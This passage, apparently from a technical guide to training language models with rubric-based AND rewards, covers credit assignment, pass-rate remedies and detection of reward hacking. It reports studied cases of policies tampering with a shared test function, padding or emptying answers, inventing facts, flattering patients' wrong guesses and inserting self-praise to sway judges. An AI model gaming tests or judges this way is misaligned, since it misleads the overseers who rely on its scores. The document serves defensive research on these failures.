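When VeriGate does use the scores, it gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then standardises these sums over every step in the group. Suppose two wrong solutions have step scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2). The sums are (1.8, 0.9, 0.1) and (1.4, 0.5, 0.2), and the advantages are about (+1.59, +0.13, −1.16) and (+0.94, −0.51, −0.99). The first step of the better solution gets the most credit. But if scores are never negative, early steps tend to get larger sums than late ones, and adding more steps increases them further, which could unfairly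 favour longer solutions.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final answer only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, always used | 10.0 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, used only when all answers fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages, always used | 21.7 |
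| VeriGate's step advantages, used only when all answers fail | 27.8 |

Restricting the scores to groups with no correct answer made by far the biggest difference. It rescued even the crude version that multiplies the scores together. VeriGate itself gained 3.0 points over GRPO, but only 1.2 over Dr. GRPO, a simpler variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points. (The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% average the relative improvements on each benchmark.)

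Accuracy stayed below 2% on a separate set of hard problems, even with VeriGate. The step scores gave the policy a learning signal, but it didn't learn to solve those problems in the time available.

### Separate tests for the goal and for guidance

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, by Yu, Wu and Ke, separates the definition of success from the signals that help a system reach it. Pass-fail tests, such as whether a robot's torso is above a certain height, define the goal. Indicative tests return numbers, such as the height itself, and only guide learning. The method was tested on simulated robots, not on language models.

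The method compares two attempts on the pass-fail tests first. If both pass every one, they tie. Otherwise the attempt that passes more tests wins, and if the numbers are equal, the one that passes the harder test wins. The indicative tests are used only to break any remaining ties. The method trains a reward model on these comparisons, so nobody has to choose weights.

In a running task, the robot had to stay upright, keep its torso high and move fast. With a hand-designed weighted reward, it ran fast and upright but too low, even though the reward gave height more weight than uprightness. The robot trained with the test-driven method ran as fast and met both posture goals, but it moved less steadily. On several tasks, the test-driven method was slower to learn at first because it had to learn the reward as well.

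If applied to replies, these rules would rank a reply that passes two easy criteria above one that passes only the essential criterion. Among incomplete replies, passing easy criteria would then compensate for failing the essential one. Yamashita and colleagues' Pareto rankings avoid this by leaving such pairs unranked.

### Limiting partial credit

Splitting prompts, resampling, changing the temperature and HiR all work without letting one criterion make up for another. Token-level credit allows little of this, because it mostly shifts credit within an answer. POW3R, the fixed-point advantage and test-driven ranking give credit to answers that pass only some criteria, and VeriGate does so only when every answer fails.

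A designer can copy VeriGate's restriction without a process reward model by adding a small fraction reward to the AND reward:

R = AND + λ × fraction

In the earlier group of eight refund replies with one full pass, setting λ to 0.1 gives the full pass an advantage of +2.64, the two replies that missed only one criterion −0.30, and the worst reply −0.48. Every failure still gets a negative advantage. If no reply passes everything, the advantages depend only on the fraction of criteria passed, as they would with partial credit. This effect shrinks automatically as full passes become common.

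Lowering λ during training does not weaken partial credit in groups where every reply fails, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. To weaken it, the designer has to shrink the advantages directly or set λ to exactly zero at some point.

Limiting partial credit matters on prompts that never produce a full pass, because partial credit could otherwise determine what the policy learns from them throughout the run. The policy might settle for the easy criteria, as it did in FizzBuzz, or move toward a wrong approach that scores well, as in Li and colleagues' coding problems. A designer can reduce both risks by giving partial credit only to answers that pass the most important criterion, provided some do, and by ending partial credit on a prompt after a fixed number of attempts. These limits may not always be worth adding, since Li and colleagues saw no clear benefit from switching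 from a fraction reward to an AND reward.

### Choosing a remedy from the measured pass rate

Before training, the designer can sample 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and record every verdict. A full-pass rate of 1% would produce about 32 full passes among the 3,200 answers. The table assumes groups of eight and prompts of similar difficulty. If the full passes come from only a few prompts, the designer should rely on the share of groups with a signal. The boundaries come from the arithmetic above, since no experiment has compared all these remedies.

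| Full-pass rate | Groups with a signal | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 92% | At least half | A plain AND reward, dropping no-signal groups |
| 1% to 8% | 8% to 50% | HiR if the constraints can be deleted; otherwise resampling, at 2 to 13 times the answers |
| Below 1%, but some answers pass each criterion | Below 8% | Shorter versions of the prompts, then HiR; partial credit in all-fail groups if neither works |
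| Below 1%, and no answer passes some criterion | Few or none | Checking the verifier, then example answers for that criterion |

Above 92%, most groups have no signal because every answer passes, and the designer needs harder prompts or stricter criteria.

If no answer passes a criterion, more sampling is usually wasteful. The verifier may be rejecting correct answers, or the threshold may be too high for the model's current ability. If neither is the problem, the designer can show the policy successful examples, or temporarily score that criterion on a scale and restore it to the AND once some answers pass.

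The designer should repeat the measurement about every hundred steps, on the same prompts, because a remedy that was needed at the start may become useless once the pass rate rises. Partial credit in particular should stop as soon as the AND reward can provide a signal without it.

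## What an AND reward still lets through, and how to detect it

Regular full passes show that the policy can satisfy the verifiers, but not necessarily that it writes good answers. An AND reward stops a high score on one listed criterion from offsetting a failure on another, but it doesn't account for qualities missing from the list or quality above the pass marks, and it doesn't correct wrong verdicts. A wrong verdict can do more damage than it would under a summed reward, because it can turn an answer that deserves 0 into a lone success with a very large advantage.

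### Qualities that no criterion names

A refund reply could meet all five criteria and still invent a reason for the delay. No criterion covers invented reasons, so the reply would get the full reward.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of a world with limited resources, and a system whose reward covers only some of those attributes. It derives the conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. If a rewarded attribute and an omitted one draw on the same resource, the system can increase the first by reducing the second, with no loss of reward. In a written answer, the limited resources include space and the reader's attention.

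An AND reward limits this pressure in one respect, because the reward cannot rise any further once an answer passes every criterion. The theoretical result concerns optimisation without end. But a policy trained on a long rubric seldom passes every criterion, and until it does, training can keep favouring extra text that might satisfy one more.

The clearest experiment used a weighted sum as its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In one medical run, the verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred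 the starting model's answers on 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics may explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, or that something is absent, carried 8.6%. Training raised the pass rate on the presence criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the rate on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

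An AND reward might have helped with the faults that the rubrics did cover, because a false claim would have removed the whole reward instead of a few percent of it. It could not have kept responses concise on prompts where no criterion mentioned conciseness. In the medical study described earlier, the policies trained with grouped ANDs also did worse on clinicians' criteria that their rewards left out.

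Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and language models made all the comparisons, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction was the same in all four main runs. A better verifier reduced the loss but didn't remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoid using judges by choosing a task with an exact answer. Their 4-billion-parameter model explains why a piece of software allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. The decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, and a program can work out every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The exact score therefore rises when an explanation cites the features that mattered and falls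 when it cites others.

The model was then trained on a flawed score that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation could pass by citing nearly everything. One padded explanation cited eight features when three were enough. After 150 steps, the flawed score on held-out cases was 0.940, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905.

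In ten further runs with different software and settings, the model always did worse with the flawed score than with the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The shortfall was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller. None of these rewards was an AND, but an AND of "correct decision" and "sufficient reasons" would have had the same flaw, and adding a third criterion to check for irrelevant features would have fixed it.

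This failure looks like success in the logs because pass rates rise on every listed criterion, often along with answer length. Only an evaluation that doesn't rely on the rubric shows the drop in quality. The best remedy is to write some criteria as prohibitions, include one broad criterion about whether the answer serves the person asking, and revise the list when new faults appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating an incomplete reward over time can lead to better outcomes than leaving it fixed.

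### Quality above the threshold, and answers that barely try

An AND reward gives the same reward of 1 to a reply that barely passes every criterion and to an excellent one. A noisy judge reduces this problem slightly, because it often fails borderline replies. If an apology needs a 7 to pass and the judge is typically off by a point, improving from 7 to 8 still makes a pass more likely. But a policy whose apologies start at 10 could drift down to 9 and lose almost no reward.

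A worse problem is that near-empty answers can pass. A blank reply promises no discount, contains no false statement and stays under 150 words. Designers add criteria that forbid things to catch faults the existing criteria don't name, but adding several of them also makes it easier to pass by writing very little.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a mild version of this in a model trained to write summaries consistent with the source article. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary contains little that could contradict the article. The reward was a continuous score, but a consistency gate would have the same weakness. Under an AND rule, one model in the RUBAS study learned to stop calling tools, which may be a more extreme case.

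A threshold that is too easy also ends the training signal. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a reward that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. The reward reached 1.000 almost at once, and 137 of the 150 steps then produced no update. The exact score ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started. In a replication, one such run finished 0.094 below its counterpart trained on the exact score, about as bad as the runs trained on the padded explanations. The problem was not visible in the run's own reward.

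A growing share of groups in which every answer passes is a warning sign, especially if the answers are getting shorter or more alike. The designer can give graded credit to answers that pass every gate, as in the refund reward, so that better answers still get a higher reward. At least one gate should check for substance, such as the correct refund date. It also helps to score a few deliberately useless answers before training, such as a blank one, a refusal, a copy of the prompt and a template that would suit any customer. If any of them gets the full reward, the list needs another criterion.

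### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

An answer that fails two criteria has to fool two checks. If each check wrongly accepts a failure 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the answer passes both 1% of the time. If the errors always coincide, it passes 10% of the time, and the extra check adds no protection. For errors with correlation ρ and the same false-acceptance rate a, the chance that both checks accept is

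a² + ρ × a × (1 − a)

With a at 10%, a correlation of 0.07 gives 1.6% and a correlation of 0.56 gives 6.0%.

Those two correlations come from measurements of judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using a different company's model helped little. Across a larger set of frontier judges, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among Google's models.

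The correlation between frontier judges and small open models was only 0.07, which makes the small models useful as a second opinion, although they were right only about two thirds of the time. Combining both kinds gave the most accurate majority vote on a safety dataset. On the main benchmark, the three frontier judges alone scored 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the combination.

Requiring several judges to agree before a gate opens is itself an AND, and it gives less assurance than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula for k judges whose errors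 have average correlation ρ:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Both studies measured several judges answering one question. An AND reward often has one judge answer several questions about the same text, and neither study measured how correlated those answers are. The correlation is probably positive, since a confident tone or an impressive length could sway every verdict.

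This problem predates rubric rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined them in groups of five. When they used the reward to select the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their initial training, and 90% with five trained separately from the start. Taking the lowest of the five scores, the closest counterpart to an AND, generally did no better than averaging them. Reinforcement learning still exploited the faults the five models shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data.

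Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit that all three panel judges rejected into three types. In 36.0%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted something related but not specific enough. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

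A designer can split compound criteria into separate ones and ask the judge to quote the passage that satisfies each. Each split adds another chance of a false rejection, so the designer should split only the most important criteria. Checking some criteria with a program also helps, because the features that mislead a judge are unlikely to affect a program that compares dates.

A growing gap between the training verifier's judgments and a better verifier's is the sign of a shared blind spot. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of new credit, from criteria the policy had newly passed since the previous check 25 steps earlier, that the panel unanimously rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

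In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that such a gap can open late in training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they also graded the answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical prompts from outside the training set, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

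Their remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing in the steps that omit that criterion. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. This slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

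Yang and colleagues used a weighted sum. With an AND reward, dropout would also make full passes more common, because fewer criteria would apply at each step. But a policy would sometimes earn the full reward despite getting the refund date wrong, so essential criteria should apply at every step.

### When true passes are rare

Suppose 0.1% of a policy's answers truly pass every criterion, and the verifiers together accept 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are rewarded correctly and 999 are rewarded by mistake. About 91% of the rewarded answers are false passes, even though the verifiers are right about 99% of all answers. The table gives the share of rewarded answers that are false passes, assuming the verifiers never reject a correct answer.

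| Answers that truly pass | 0.1% of failures accepted | 1% of failures accepted | 5% of failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 5% | 2% | 16% | 49% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 4% | 17% |

In the first row, at 1% acceptance, about 8.5% of groups of eight would contain a rewarded answer. Usually the only rewarded answer in the group would be a false pass, and GRPO would give it a large advantage because it was the only success.

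Longer lists raise the share of false passes as well. If the criteria and the verifiers' errors are independent, the share of rewarded answers that are genuine is the product, over all the criteria, of

p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

where p is the pass rate on a criterion and a is the rate at which its verifier accepts failures. With pass rates of 70% and false acceptance at 10%, 19% of rewarded answers are false with five criteria, 34% with ten and 57% with twenty. Real judges can be much worse than that. With the error rates that Dash and colleagues measured for their smaller judge, 48% of rewarded answers would be false with only five criteria.

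The harm from false passes depends on what they have in common. If the verifier accepts failing answers at random, those answers share no particular flaw, and their effects on training tend to cancel out. This may be why a little random acceptance did no harm in Zeng and colleagues' noise experiment. But if the verifier accepts them because of some feature, such as a confident tone, training makes that feature more common, which produces more false passes.

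Frequent random errors in the verifier still hurt training. Arunkumar and colleagues randomly changed which features the verifier counted as cited. With a 5% chance of error per feature, the exact score still rose from 0.731 to 0.821. With a 15% chance, which affected about 80% of the answers, it fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another.

In the original experiment, a verifier that was too generous lowered the final score 2.3 times as much as one that was too strict, for the same rate of ranking mistakes. In the replication the ratio was 3.2, but that figure is very uncertain (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5). If the choice is close, a designer should still prefer the stricter verifier, provided enough true passes remain to train on.

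When passes are rare, it is practical to check each one again with a more expensive verifier. If only 1.1% of answers earn a reward, a second verifier that costs 20 times as much adds about a fifth to the cost of judging. If it also accepts 1% of failures, and its errors are independent of the first verifier's, the share of passes that are false drops from 91% to 9%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the share drops only to 85%. The second check therefore has to work differently from the first, for example by running a program or asking a person. Starting with prompts that the policy can often answer correctly also helps, because true passes then outnumber false ones.

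### Tampering with a shared test

Fifty unit tests usually all run inside the same program. An answer that can change that program can pass all fifty at once, and adding more tests doesn't prevent this.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment with this weakness for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. An answer earned a reward of 3 for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. The tests ran inside a function called run_tests(), which an answer could replace by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt did not suggest doing so.

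In all ten training runs of Qwen3-4B on hard problems, of which the starting model solved 20%, answers that exploited the loophole came to outnumber correct ones. When easier problems were mixed in and the starting model solved 49%, this happened in six runs out of ten, and about 70 steps later on average. The difference between ten runs and six could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), but the evidence for the delay is much stronger. Models trained on the easier set also solved about 4% more of the test problems. These runs are the closest experimental support for the argument about rare passes, because false passes took longer to outnumber honest ones when honest ones were more common at the start.

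Wong and colleagues also trained models with penalties for answers that a monitor flagged as reward hacking. Their best combination used easier prompts, a stronger judge and a lower threshold for the penalty. Compared with no penalty, it cut reward hacking by 23.2 percentage points in medical chat, where the policy had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, and by 86.2 points in biography writing, where it had learned to invent facts. However, when a misconduct detector is used as a gate, training also optimises the policy to pass the detector. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring cannot replace careful environment design.

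For code, careful design means running the tests in a separate process that the answer cannot change, loading a fresh copy of them each time, and confirming that every test ran. Answers graded by a judge can contain a similar trick. He et al. saw models add long self-evaluations claiming that they had met the requirements. These could influence every verdict at once, so He et al. added criteria against them. Removing such passages before the judge reads the answer would be more direct.

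Tampering tends to make all the pass rates rise suddenly and together. Ordinary learning under an AND reward should raise them less evenly, because the reward pushes hardest on the criterion that fails most often. To check for tampering, the designer can run the rewarded programs against a second copy of the tests in a different system.

### A checking procedure

Before training, the designer should test the reward with the useless answers described above and try to tamper with the tests. The designer should also audit the verifier as Arunkumar and colleagues did, by preparing pairs of answers whose true order is known and measuring how often the reward scores the worse one higher, with each tie counted as half. The reward that checked only the decision scored 0.504, which is about chance, and the one that missed padding scored 0.208. A language-model judge scored 0.090 in a similar audit,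 and the run trained on it ended level with the runs trained on the exact score. An AND reward produces many ties because all failing answers get 0. Ties should be counted separately from reversals, which train the policy in the wrong direction instead of just wasting a comparison.

An audit cannot anticipate everything the policy will write later. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, lists three ways to validate a verifier: its agreement with human labels, the quality of the policy it trains, and its behaviour under reward hacking. Only the first is possible without a training run.

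The designer should therefore set aside 200 prompts, write a few held-out criteria and save a checkpoint at every evaluation. The first five checks in the table can run every 20 steps. The last two take more effort, so they can run every 100 steps or whenever another check gives a warning. The limits are starting points based on sampling error and judgement, and no experiment has tested them together.

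| Check | Result that calls for action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate for each criterion and for all together | All the rates jump within a few steps | Pause and read the rewarded answers |
| No-signal groups, with all-pass and all-fail groups counted separately | More than half are all-pass, or nearly all are all-fail | Stop, then change the prompts or thresholds |
| Median answer length | It doubles or halves | Pause and read the rewarded answers |
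| Held-out criteria | The pass rate falls 10 points below the starting model's | Stop |
| Full-pass rate under a judge from a second family | It falls at two checks in a row while the training reward rises | Stop |
| Blind comparison with the starting model, without the rubric | The trained model wins fewer than 86 of 200 decided pairs | Stop |
| Reading 60 rewarded answers | Any tampering, or more than six false passes | Stop |

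Whether the second judge's score rises or falls matters more than how high it is. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias may make a judge's scores too low throughout, but it cannot make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. The second judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, so a person should read some of the answers on which the two judges disagree. A small set of human labels is also worth having, because frontier judges from different companies share many errors.

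In the blind comparison, the judge or person should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. With 200 pairs and no real difference, chance alone would usually give the trained model between 86 and 114 wins. This check is the most likely to reveal damage to qualities that nobody thought to list. The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues would have failed it easily, despite its strong verifier and rising rubric scores.

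Reading the rewarded answers is slow, but it can uncover faults that every automatic check misses. If none of 60 randomly chosen rewarded answers is a false pass, false passes probably make up less than 5% of all rewarded answers. Whoever reads the answers should decide whether each one deserved its reward before seeing the verdicts.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that takes fewer resources, for teams that cannot run a second judge often. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers and measure how much less probability the policy assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak verifier's score kept climbing almost to the end. But the gap tracks only what the rubric covers. In the strong-verifier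 medical run, it kept narrowing until late in training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

A designer can also test the detection procedure on a judge with known biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately build such biases into a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit them. For example, a short run with a judge that favours any reply containing a certain phrase would show whether the checks catch the problem and how many steps they take.

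Held-out criteria stop being useful for evaluation once the designer tunes the reward to raise scores on them. If one exposes a real fault, the designer should add it to the reward and write a new one for evaluation. After stopping a run, the designer should repair the criterion or verifier that caused the decline and then resume training from the last checkpoint before the decline began. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, this would have meant returning to about step 240 and discarding the next 360 steps.
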